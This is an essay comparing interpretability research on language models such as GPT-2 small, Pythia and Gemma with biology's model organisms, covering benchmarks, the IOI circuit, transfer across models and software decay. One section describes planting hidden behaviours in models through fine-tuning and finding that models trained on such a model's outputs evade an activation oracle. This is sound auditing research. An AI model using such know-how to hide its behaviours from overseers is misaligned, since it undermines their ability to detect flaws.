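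When Chanin deleted 500 latents, scores on this metric and on spurious correlation removal got worse as the SAEs trained. Taken at face value, this would mean training makes an SAE worse.

He then trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures could tell the versions apart better than chance, and four of those seven measure only the quality of the copy. On several of the others, a different version scored best with each seed. When Chanin compared SAEs with larger differences in design and sparsity, the measures agreed much more. SAEBench can therefore support a claim that two designs are very different, but it is a poor guide to the small improvements that most new papers report.

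### A new law and an old list of heads

Shared specimens are most valuable when one group's findings become another group's test material. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* is a good example. It proposes a law for how components compensate when an experimenter disturbs another component earlier in the network:

E(λ) = a + γλ

E is how much the later component helps the right answer. The dose λ is 1 when the earlier component works normally, 0 when the experimenter has moved its output halfway to its value on the opposite prompt, and −1 when the swap is complete. If γ is negative, the later component is a counterweight, which helps less when the earlier signal is strong and more when it is weak. On this account, the later component already opposes the earlier signal before any damage, and damage weakens the signal it opposes rather than switching it on.

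The researchers first tested the law on true-or-false questions in four models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, where 68 of 81 components followed it. But they had chosen those components themselves by looking for links to words such as "true" and "false". They turned to GPT-2 small and IOI because other people had already chosen the heads and assigned their roles. The division between heads the experiment could affect and heads it couldn't "was settled before this work began".

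Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Wang and colleagues had listed five of them as backup heads. Head 10.7, McDougall and colleagues' copy suppression head, had the steepest slope, −0.886. The next steepest was −0.127. None of the heads that the swap couldn't reach followed the law.

One of the exceptions was head 11.10, the other negative name mover, whose response was curved. The researchers suspected that it was responding mainly to 10.7. When they controlled 10.7 as well, the response became nearly a straight line. They proposed this explanation only after seeing the curve, but the test could have counted against it.

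The evidence is limited to ten heads and one task, and the contrast between heads in earlier and later layers weakens if the researchers leave out the undisturbed runs. Still, the old list provided a test that they could not have arranged to suit their theory. Crick and Brenner had a similar advantage when they used a gene that Benzer had already mapped.

### More than a common specimen

Ankeny and Leonelli count a heavily used species as a model organism only if it also has stock centres that supply standard strains, databases that collect what people learn, and a community that shares both. Members can use these resources, and in return they should send strains to the stock centre, contribute data and sometimes help maintain the database. Researchers on thale cress call this rule "share and survive". Before the genome projects of the 1990s, these communities relied on newsletters, annual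 meetings and exchanges between laboratories, much as the phage group did.

Websites such as Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, give interpretability an excellent stock centre because they supply perfect copies at almost no cost. Researchers also commonly share their work. Both benchmark groups published their data and code, and Chanin released the SAEs he had trained for his audit.

Only part of the database exists. Neuronpedia has a page for each latent in many SAEs, but researchers seem to have no comparable record of what each attention head in GPT-2 small does, with the evidence for and against. Someone who wants to know about head 9.6 has to find and reconcile the papers. Wang and colleagues call it 9.6, while Makou and colleagues call it L9H6. Makou and colleagues point out that software libraries also use different names for the same components, so researchers who combine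 libraries may have to translate the names.

Researchers also have little obligation to contribute findings. MIB comes closest to requiring it, because a group must upload its circuits in a standard format to appear on its public ranking.

Ankeny and Leonelli's other criterion is the purpose of the research. Researchers study a model organism to understand it as a whole, combining genetics, development, physiology and eventually ecology. An experimental organism is useful for a particular question, as pigeons are for behaviour. By that standard, GPT-2 small is still mostly an experimental organism, since much of the best-known work on it concerns a few tasks and few researchers are trying to combine the findings into an account of the whole model. Pythia is somewhat closer to a model organism because its checkpoints let researchers study development and mechanism in the same models.

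### Whether the results have built on one another

The best example from interpretability is the history of the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues identified its heads in 2022. McDougall and colleagues explained what one of them does more generally, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* used both results to test its law. Mueller and colleagues repeated and extended the experiment that separated the position signal from the name signal. The original study had treated the four S-inhibition heads as a group. The new one compared ways of assigning whole heads to the two signals, and found that the best match was 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 for position and 8.10 for the name.

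Methods have improved in the same cumulative way. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB. One team combined the scores of existing methods and reached an area under the curve of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for the best all-round method in the original comparison. Another team addressed the kind of instability that Méloux and colleagues describe by resampling the data and discarding connections whose effect kept changing between helpful and harmful.

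One objection is that only four teams entered the competition, three for finding circuits and one for locating variables. The retest by Makou and colleagues also shows that parts of the most studied circuit are still unsettled. And if researchers use noisy metrics to choose the best SAE design, later work may rely on an advantage the design doesn't have.

A more serious objection is that work on a shared model tends to accumulate descriptions rather than measurements that can be combined. Benzer could combine the results of many crosses into one genetic map because the mutants all came from T4. Two groups that measure the lead of "Mary" over "John" usually can't combine their numbers, because they used different prompts. They can pass on a description instead, such as "head 10.7 suppresses words the model already expects".

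On balance, interpretability researchers have built on each other's descriptions of components, but much less on each other's measurements. MIB could change that if more groups adopt it. Interpretability researchers also have not yet produced a result as general as the triplet code, which phage researchers found in T4 and which holds far beyond phages. But that discovery came 17 years after the treaty, and the IOI circuit dates only from 2022.

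## What concentration on a few models can hide

Studying the T phages alone could not have revealed lysogeny, which the phage group knew about from other phages. Interpretability researchers may have similar blind spots. Whether they would notice depends on how much they study models other than the favourites and how well findings carry over between models.

### How concentrated the work is

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles from before August 2025 on syntactic knowledge in transformer language models, and extracted 3,074 results. BERT, which Google released in 2018, accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. The four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and mBERT) account for 62%. Since RoBERTa and mBERT are variants of BERT, GPT-2 must account for at least 4%.

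The reviewers think BERT became dominant because it was available early, performed well and suited many research questions. GPT-2 small became popular for similar reasons.

BERT reads a whole sentence at once and fills in missing words, while GPT-2 and its successors, like most current chat models, read from left to right. Of the articles, 59% studied only models of BERT's type, 28% studied only left-to-right models, and 13% compared the two. The type seems to affect results. Models of BERT's type tended to do better on a common test of whether a model rates "Many girls insulted themselves" as more likely than "Many girls insulted herself". The average result in this literature therefore mostly describes models of BERT's type rather than language models in general, though most of the newer studies use left-to-right models.

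The same literature concentrates on English. Across 113 languages, accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each step up a scale of how much digital material a language has. English is at the top of that scale, so English results probably overstate how well the models handle syntax in most languages.

For research on mechanisms more broadly, Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the vast majority of work had covered three families: convolutional networks for images, text models based on BERT, and text models based on GPT. These families are too broad to show how much of the work used GPT-2 small itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* gives a rough idea. It used six published studies that described what each component of a circuit does and grouped the components by role. Three of the circuits are in GPT-2 small, and the others are in GPT-2 medium, Pythia-160M and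 LLaMA-7B. Six studies are a tiny sample, and they were not chosen to represent the field.

More experiments on the same model can't make up for a lack of models. Suppose researchers want to know the average of some quantity across a class of models, such as how much of a task depends on one attention head. If they spread n experiments evenly over k models, the expected squared error of their estimate is

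error² = B/k + W/n

B is the variance between models, and W is the variance between experiments on one model. If both equal 1, then 100 experiments on a single model give an error² of 1.01, while ten experiments on each of ten models give 0.11. Another thousand experiments on the single model would barely help, because they only reduce the second term. (The formula assumes that the models are a fair sample of the class, which, as Trott points out, nobody yet knows how to draw.)

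### A substitute for common ancestry

Biologists also generalise from very few species, and philosophers have asked what justifies this. Levy and Currie argue in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* that a biologist treats a fruit fly as a specimen of a wider class, and needs some reason to think the fly is representative.

When a finding about one species holds for another, the reason is often shared ancestry. If several related species share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, and its other descendants have probably kept it. For example, nobody can measure the metabolism of a living colossal squid, which is rare and lives in the deep sea. Biologists estimated it from smaller squid in the same family. They concluded that the colossal squid needs far less food than other top predators in its waters, and suggested that it waits for prey instead of chasing it. Evolution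 is less likely to have changed more basic traits, so findings about cell division apply to more species than findings about wings.

The other reason is what Levy and Currie call circumstantial evidence. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how a nerve signal travels, working mostly on a squid's giant nerve fibre. Earlier experiments had shown that sodium and potassium had similar effects in cuttlefish, frogs, crustaceans and several other organisms. This partial similarity made it reasonable to expect the same mechanism in those organisms.

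Levy and Currie think that inference from ancestry is unique to biology, or nearly so. Language models from different developers usually have no common ancestor, because each training run starts from new random weights. But they have similar causes: almost the same architecture, overlapping web text, and the same objective of predicting the next token.

Shared causes are a weaker basis for inference than shared descent. A descendant has its ancestor's trait unless something removed it, whereas two separately trained models will develop the same trait only if their training leaves little room for alternatives. This is closer to homoplasy, in which separate lineages evolve a similar trait independently. Models should therefore agree well on simple components that are very useful for predicting text, and poorly where many arrangements work equally well. The evidence so far fits this. Previous-token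 heads appear in many models, but models that differ only in random seed, and so share all three causes, can use different numbers of heads for indirect object identification (IOI).

Some language models do have ancestors. A chat model starts from the weights of its base model, which is presumably why most SAE latents carry over from one to the other. Models can also be trained on other models' output, as the TinyStories models were on text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is a little like the exchange of genes between unrelated bacteria, which some microbiologists cite as a reason not to generalise from *E. coli*.

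Only circumstantial evidence is available for most comparisons between model families. Such evidence can be good, as it was for Hodgkin and Huxley, but they had it because others had already experimented on frogs and cuttlefish. A field that studies very few models produces little evidence of this kind.

Convenience can also bias which species or models researchers study. Levy and Currie discuss a complaint by the biologists Jessica Bolker and Rudolf Raff that species that are easy to keep in a laboratory tend to lack features such as complex life cycles. Findings about them may apply only to other species that lack those features. GPT-2 small and the Pythia models are convenient partly because they are small base models, so researchers can't learn much from them about mechanisms that later training produces.

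By this standard, Google's Gemma models are perhaps the closest thing to a classical model organism. Google trained them much as developers train other general-purpose models, without planting a flaw in them, and researchers have studied them in depth with the Gemma Scope autoencoders. Findings about Gemma are therefore at least about a kind of model that people build and use. This is a good reason to study Gemma, but it doesn't show how far any particular finding extends. Interpretability researchers have one advantage here. With enough money, they can train a new model with one suspected cause changed, whereas biologists can't rerun the evolution of the squid.

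### Apple, Google and two familiar heads

Ortu and colleagues provided one direct test of transfer between models in 2024, when they studied how models respond to prompts that contradict what they learned in training. One such prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model can complete with the true answer, "Apple", or by copying "Google". They reported that a few attention heads largely determine which answer the model gives, in both GPT-2 small and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia.

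In GPT-2 small they concentrated on heads 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues had already named as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. These heads appear to oppose the copying of "Google" much as they oppose the copying of "Mary". To strengthen this effect, the researchers multiplied the attention that each head gives, at the last token, to the false answer:

A(last token, false answer) ← 5 × A(last token, false answer)

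Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. The prompts were supposed to cover only facts that the model knew, but without the false statement, GPT-2 small's top answer was right on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. After they filtered the prompts properly, the main findings held up on both models. Strengthening the two heads in GPT-2 small raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

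In Llama 3.1 8B, which is close in size to the larger Pythia, the same method of ranking heads picked out one head that favoured the copied answer and two that favoured the true one. Switching off the first head, or strengthening the other two, raised the share of true answers from 15% to only 22%.

Llama may spread this work over more heads, or the ranking method may have missed the important ones. The method applies the model's final readout to its intermediate activity, an approach that earlier work had found unreliable in some larger models. In Llama it detected almost nothing in the first 15 layers, and about half of the two answers' scores appeared only in the last layer. The experiment shows that the procedure from GPT-2 small doesn't work well on Llama, but not whether Llama has the mechanism.

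Even the result for GPT-2 small depended heavily on the prompts. Over half of the original prompts were about vehicles or electronics, categories in which product names often contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Strengthening the two heads made true answers the majority in those two categories and in telecoms, but copied answers still outnumbered true ones in all the others.

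Rewording the prompt mattered about as much as changing the heads, though this comparison used a somewhat different set of facts. When the second sentence became a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", half of GPT-2 small's answers were true with no change to the heads. A shared set of prompts can mislead a field in the same way as a shared model, and two groups that use both will agree even if both are misled.

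### Four tasks in three models

Xu made a broader comparison of three models on four tasks. The models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each use about 1 billion parameters per token. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, meaning that it has 7 billion parameters in total but uses only some of them for each token. The tasks were IOI, completing a range of dates with a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and remembering which of two people lives in which city.

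Xu looked for types of heads, such as name movers and previous-token heads, whose attention patterns were known from earlier work, mostly on GPT-2 small. He replaced the output of each group of heads with its average and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, he did the same to ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table gives the most important group in each case and the change in accuracy in percentage points.

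| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | name movers, −18 |
| Later year | heads attending to the first year, −69 | heads attending to the first year, −1 | previous-token heads, −6 |
| Next in sequence | successor heads, −38 | successor heads, −81 | previous-token heads, −58 |
| Who lives where | no group from the first search; −16 after a second | previous-token heads, −32 | previous-token heads, −38 |

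The models differ most on IOI. Removing previous-token heads almost destroys Pythia's ability to do the task, but it improves OLMo's accuracy by 6 points and OLMoE's by 26. On the city task, removing the heads that Xu's first search found in Pythia raised accuracy by 37 points.

Previous-token heads lead in five of the 12 cases, and on the city task their effects in OLMo and OLMoE are fairly close, at 32 and 38 points. Xu's conclusion that no two cases have the same leading group with a similar effect is therefore too strong. Some of the effects are also less specific than they look. In OLMo, the successor heads are all in the first layer, where removing any five heads lowers performance by 58 points on average.

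The remaining differences are also hard to interpret. Removing a component measures how much the model's performance depends on it while everything else still works, so the result reflects backups as well as the component's role. Removing Pythia's name movers alone improved accuracy by 7 points. Removing them together with the S-inhibition heads cut it by 53 points and made the model score the wrong name above the right one. Two models could therefore follow the same steps but have backups for different ones. Tigges and colleagues found the same broad steps for IOI across several sizes of Pythia. Xu's comparison is good evidence that a ranking of the most important heads doesn't transfer, but much weaker evidence that the models solve the task differently.

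### The universality reply

Defenders of work on a few models can answer that these differences are minor. According to the universality hypothesis, networks trained on similar tasks develop similar features and circuits, so someone who understands one model well also understands much of the others.

Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models converge on similar algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge on a common form. In their 2026 survey, they find support for the weak version in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models, tasks and scales. Xu cites the example of the successor head, which earlier researchers found in GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and several other models. The strong version has less support. The evidence for it is usually a score of how similar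 two models' representations are, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

Weak universality would justify using GPT-2 small to form hypotheses about what to look for in other models, but not assuming that a head will be equally important in them or that a remedy that works on one model will work on another. Barez and colleagues add that if only the weak version holds, even a complete account of one model may not generalise.

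The evidence for weak universality is also biased, because researchers mostly search new models for mechanisms they already know. They can find that a familiar mechanism recurs but are unlikely to discover one that GPT-2 lacks. Such a search can even pick out the wrong component. Successor heads normally attend to the current item in a sequence, but Xu's search for them in Pythia 1B gave the highest score to a head that puts 91% of its attention on the previous token and only 7% on the current one. The head scored well because it gave almost no attention to other tokens.

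Methods seem to transfer between models better than findings do. Sharkey and colleagues cite techniques developed on transformers that also worked on some state space models, which process text by updating a running summary. Xu also used one procedure on all three models, though it picked out different heads. Transferable methods are more useful than transferable findings if researchers are willing to repeat the work on each new model, but then the results from the old model save them less effort.

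### The recipe behind a planted behaviour

Researchers who use planted-behaviour models share a training method as well as particular models. They usually fine-tune a finished chat model on text that demonstrates or describes the behaviour. If this leaves traces that a naturally arising flaw would not, the whole field could be developing tools that detect the fine-tuning rather than the behaviour.

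Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any discussion of the military. They trained these behaviours into two models with about 1 billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, using seven methods.

Six of the methods fine-tune a finished model on example conversations, invented documents about the behaviour, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated text. The seventh adds the behaviour to the data for an earlier stage of OLMo's original training, which also used pairs of better and worse answers. This is closer to how a flaw might arise in ordinary development. With repeats and variants, the suite has 61 models.

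A behaviour is easier to detect if the model shows it more often, so the researchers adjusted the training to make the rates similar within each group. They also checked that a language model usually could not guess the behaviour from ordinary replies. It sometimes could for one group, the submarine models, so they left that group out of the main results.

They then tried several tools for reading a model's activity, including an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models. For comparison, the researchers made "student" models by training a clean model of the other family on the replies of a model with a planted behaviour. The students showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, but the oracle identified it in them only 16.3% of the time.

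The teacher's own training still mattered:

| How the researchers trained the teacher | Oracle's accuracy on its students |
|---|---|
| Example conversations | 28.9% |
| Invented documents | 21.7% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% |

One explanation the researchers suggest is that fine-tuning data has an unnatural style, which leaves a mark on the model. A student that learns from its teacher's ordinary replies doesn't acquire that mark.

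Earlier research had found that mixing in unrelated text made planted behaviours harder to detect, but in eight comparisons here, it clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. New training text for the submarine behaviour, produced in a different way, made the models harder to read with two other tools. The ranking of training methods sometimes changed between OLMo and Gemma. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, although the researchers checked this only for the cake behaviour.

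A tool's success on models with planted behaviours may depend as much on how the models were made as on the tool. The study used small models with harmless behaviours, and it can't show which recipe is the most realistic. A model that is harder to read isn't necessarily a better imitation of a natural flaw, since nobody knows how readable such a flaw would be. Until somebody does, the researchers' advice to test each tool on models from many recipes seems right. AuditBench already includes models from several recipes, but its developers did not match how strongly the models show each behaviour.

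### Why a famous circuit makes a poor exam

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what an interpretability tool should find. For ordinary models, the closest substitute for that knowledge is a published circuit, and developers of new tools often start by trying to reproduce one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* shows how this test can go wrong when the tool is itself a language model.

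Haklay and colleagues built an agent from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, gave it the components of the six published circuits, and had it explain what each component does. The agent could inspect attention patterns, patch activations, read the model's intermediate predictions and write new prompts, and it used these tools about 14 times per component. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the descriptions in the original study. The agent's explanations usually weren't a perfect match, but they were close enough to look competitive with the experts'. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments did about as well.

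The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without letting it run any experiments. It named all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads by layer and number, though the list wasn't perfect, since it gave head 2.2 as both a duplicate token head and a previous-token head. The agent's earlier work had not made this knowledge obvious, because it had not mentioned recognising the task and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms.

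To find out whether memory explained the scores, they corrupted the experimental results by mixing in shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy changed little as noise increased up to α = 0.7, then fell substantially. An agent that relied only on memory would have done equally well at any α, so this one was using the experiments. At moderate noise, the real pattern may still have been visible, or the agent may have filled gaps from memory. This test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

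Even without memorisation, a well-informed guess is often close, because researchers have described circuits for only a few simple tasks. One task is to track which object is in which box, and Claude could guess something very like the published method without running any experiments. The answer key may also be wrong. Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that noticed this would have lost marks for disagreeing with the label.

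People can overfit to a famous circuit too. If a developer keeps adjusting an automatic method until it recovers the known heads in GPT-2 small, its success there is weak evidence of how well it would work on a model nobody has studied.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They define the distance between heads a and b as

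distance(a, b) = ½ [√D_look(a, b) + √D_write(a, b)]

D_look measures how much the model's predictions change when two heads swap the weights that determine where they attend. D_write does the same for the weights that determine what they pass on. A good grouping puts heads with small distances between them together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' grouping of the IOI heads in GPT-2 small scored 0.21, while random groupings averaged −0.28 and the agent's groupings averaged 0.03.

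The scores are useful for choosing between several runs of an agent, but they measure only the grouping. A system could group the heads correctly and still describe them wrongly. On IOI, the scores' correlation with expert agreement was 0.74 in GPT-2 small but only 0.03 in Pythia-160M.

A simpler precaution would be to test the agent on a less well-known model. The Stanford models that share GPT-2 small's architecture also solve IOI, but with different heads, so an agent that repeated the published head numbers would be wrong. It could still guess the general method from memory, and only a task that nobody has written about would prevent that.

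## How reference models age, and how phages do

A reference specimen can go out of date because the specimen itself changes, or because it stops resembling the things that people want to understand. The first is the main problem for phages, and the second for language models. Phages in a stock die and mutate, and Subedi and Barr found signs of both when they opened the ampoules from 1972. But the phages in sewage today descend from those of 1944, and some are close relatives of T4. Anyone can copy a file of weights exactly, and the copy will be just as good in fifty years. But developers replace language models within a year or two, and the replacements may differ in design, training and ability.

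Whether an old model is still relevant depends on the research question. GPT-2 small is about as good for studying previous-token heads as it was in 2019, but it is no use for studying how a model decides to run a shell command, because it can't do that.

### The same weights under new software

Researchers need software to study a model's weights, and that software changes. TransformerLens, the library behind much of the work on GPT-2 small, used to rebuild every supported model inside one common implementation of the transformer. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that this made new models slow to add, and that any difference from the original code could introduce a bug. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, instead keeps each model's code from Hugging Face and attaches the researcher's tools to it. It supports 48 architectures, whereas version 2.0 started with about two dozen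 model families.

The new version also loads old models differently. The previous loader adjusted the weights, while the new one leaves them unchanged unless the user switches on a compatibility mode. The TransformerLens migration guide describes this as the biggest change in behaviour. The adjustments alter the numbers inside the model but don't affect its predictions, apart from rounding.

One adjustment subtracts the average score of all possible tokens from each token's score. If "Mary" scores 12, "John" scores 8 and the average is 5, the adjusted scores are 7 and 3. The gap is still 4, so Wang and colleagues' main measure does not change. But someone who tries to reproduce a published score for "Mary" alone could get a result that differs by 5 points without making a mistake.

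Another adjustment can change the result of an ablation. Part of an attention head's output is a constant, b:

output = Σⱼ A(i,j) × [v(xⱼ) + b] = Σⱼ A(i,j) × v(xⱼ) + b

Here v(xⱼ) is the information the head takes from token j. The attention shares A(i,j) add up to 1, so the head always contributes the same b, wherever it attends. The old loader therefore moved b out of the head and into a constant for the whole layer. If a researcher deletes the head by setting its output to zero, b stays in the model. With the new loader's default settings, the same deletion also removes b. The two deletions are therefore slightly different experiments on the same weights, and the size of the difference depends on b.

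Old code still runs. Larson intends to remove the old loader in the next major version, although the decision isn't official yet. The short name "gpt2" will also stop working then, and users will have to write "openai-community/gpt2".

TransformerLens now depends more directly on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which also changes. The *Transformers v5 release notes*, from January 2026, describe the library's first major release in five years. The release includes 1,200 sets of changes, some of them incompatible with older code, and alters how the library loads weights and splits text into tokens.

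Even with identical code, rounding can change the results. In *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16*, Bakshi (2025) loaded two copies of a 135-million-parameter model, using a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Bakshi requested the format while loading one copy and converted the other after loading. The two copies gave different scores for the word after "Gravity is", and Bakshi could not explain why.

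The differences are usually small. In a forum post, *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a user ran one model in two programs on the same type of graphics processor. The log probabilities differed by about 0.002, which means the probabilities themselves differed by about 0.2%. This was enough to change the scores from the user's method of explaining the model's answers.

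*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that a model's output depends on the type and number of processors and on how many prompts they handle at once. Two tokens sometimes have nearly equal scores, so a tiny rounding error decides which one the model writes. GPT-2 small's average lead of 3.56 for the right name is far too large for such an error to overturn. But a model that writes thousands of tokens will make many choices between tokens with closer scores, and one changed token can alter everything after it.

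Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small error can change which experts get the token. According to TransformerLens' *Special Cases*, this can greatly amplify the error. Many newer models have this design, so they may be harder to reproduce exactly than GPT-2 small.

Downloads can also disappear. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which includes Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books. In August 2023, the site that hosted Books3 removed it after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. The Pythia weights were unaffected. Google still offers the first Gemma Scope, by Lieberum and colleagues, alongside its successor.

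Interpretability researchers can guard against software decay by recording which versions they used and keeping copies. Phage researchers have no equivalent safeguard, because they can only study descendants of the T4 that Delbrück's group grew in 1944.

### How far the strongest models have moved

The table compares the main reference models with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Because the model is a mixture of experts, it uses only about 104 billion of them on each token, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). The last two columns give Kimi K3.1 Pro's size as a multiple of each reference model's.

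| Reference model | Released | Parameters | A leading model of the time | Kimi, all parameters | Kimi, parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | February 2019 | 124 million | GPT-2's largest version, 1.5 billion | 22,600 times | 840 times |
| Pythia, largest | April 2023 | 12 billion | GPT-4, size unpublished | 230 times | 9 times |
| Gemma 2, largest | June 2024 | 27 billion | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 100 times | 4 times |
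| Gemma 3, largest | March 2025 | 27 billion | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 100 times | 4 times |

In 2019 GPT-2 small was about a twelfth of the size of OpenAI's largest language model. Gemma 3 is much closer to Kimi in computation per token, but Kimi is still hard to study because its weights don't fit on an ordinary graphics card. They take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, compared with half a gigabyte for GPT-2 small.

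The designs have also diverged. GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 handle only text and use all their parameters on every token. The larger Gemma 3 models and Kimi K3.1 Pro also accept images. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the model can take in a million tokens at once, roughly 500 times as many as Pythia. To reduce the computation needed for long texts, Moonshot replaced some of the model's full attention layers with sparse ones, where each token can draw on only part of the earlier text. Researchers worked out the IOI circuit in a model where every head can draw on every earlier token, and they can't assume that heads in the sparse layers can do the same.

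A model's size is a poor guide to its ability. The largest Gemma 4 model, from April 2026, has 31 billion parameters, only slightly more than its predecessor. A later update to Codersera's *Gemma 3 vs Qwen 3* (2025) repeats Google's figures for the two generations. The score on the 2026 questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 20.8% to 89.2%, and the competitive programming rating rose from about 110 to about 2,150.

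Much of that gain probably comes from training the model to reason at length before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) ranks Gemma 4 31B level with OpenAI's GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B level with GPT-5 at its medium setting. Models small enough for university groups to study therefore now have abilities that Gemma 3 lacks.

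Those abilities also make the usual methods harder to apply. Neel Nanda pointed out in September 2025 that a reasoning model chooses thousands of tokens in sequence, partly at random, while most interpretability techniques explain a single pass through the network. The IOI circuit, for example, explains how GPT-2 small chooses one word.

Tool use makes the newest models even less like GPT-2. Agent Arena ranks models by their performance in real sessions, including whether their shell commands run without errors. In early November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models but thirteenth overall, behind twelve closed models. The gap was smaller on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, where Kimi scored 65.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. Outside researchers can't download the weights of closed models, so they have to use a reference model as a stand-in.

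### Tools that arrive late

Many researchers need sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as well as a model, and the SAEs are released later. The next table gives the delays, counted from the first release in each model family.

| Model family | First release | SAEs | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Bloom's, February 2024 | 5 years |
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | Gemma Scope, July 2024 | 1 month |
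| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | 9 months |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | 13 months |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | 3 months |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | Chanin's, June 2026 | 2 months |

GPT-2's delay was long mostly because researchers only began applying SAEs to language models in earnest in 2023. The later delays matter more, because the models had successors so soon. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first Gemma Scope on July 31, 2024, and it covered Google's newest Gemma family for more than seven months. Gemma Scope 2 did so for only three and a half months before Gemma 4 came out. By the time Alibaba released *Qwen-Scope*, its Qwen3 models already had a successor, Qwen3.5. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists Qwen3.5 among ten main open releases in January and February 2026.

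Google doesn't seem to have produced a suite for Gemma 4. On November 28, almost eight months after that model's release, Neuronpedia (2026) still listed Gemma Scope 2 as Google's latest. Neuronpedia also lists David Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 4, dated June 2026. One researcher can evidently respond faster than a large team, but Gemma Scope 2 covers ten models at several sites in every layer, which is too much to expect from one person in two months.

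A suite can stay useful after newer models appear. In November 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested released SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, all model families from before 2026. In June 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced new SAEs for Qwen3, four months after Qwen3.5 was released. Many interpretability researchers now stay with older models because tools for them already exist, much as phage researchers moved from T2 to T4 because T4 had better tools.

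### Which model to start with

In September 2025 Nanda recommended Qwen3 as a good default family. Its models come in a wide range of sizes and can answer with or without reasoning first, and most use all their parameters on every token. He advised against mixture-of-experts models where possible, because they need more hardware for the same computation. He considered Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 decent choices for work that doesn't involve reasoning. He still suggested a simple model such as GPT-2 small for learning the techniques.

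By 2026 the choice of reference model was less clear. Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed* describes 7 billion parameters as the usual scale for research and tinkering, and about 30 billion as the scale for testing whether an open model is useful in practice. It names Qwen3.5 27B as the leader of the larger class and Gemma 4 31B as a rival. It also describes Gemma 4's standard open licence as an improvement, since earlier Gemma models had usage restrictions.

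But researchers had trouble with the newer Qwen models, which matters to anyone who makes planted-behaviour models. An Interconnects episode on PodRocket reports that Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 were "tricky to get working" in research on later training, partly because of their architecture and the available software. There were few complaints about Gemma, though possibly because fewer researchers were using it.

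Neuronpedia's list in late November gives a rough idea of which models have tools. Of its 43 models, 21 are from the Gemma family and 12 are from the Qwen family, while GPT-2 and Pythia have one each. Several are recent, including Qwen3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The list measures uploads rather than use, but it suggests that Gemma and Qwen have become the usual models for work with released tools.

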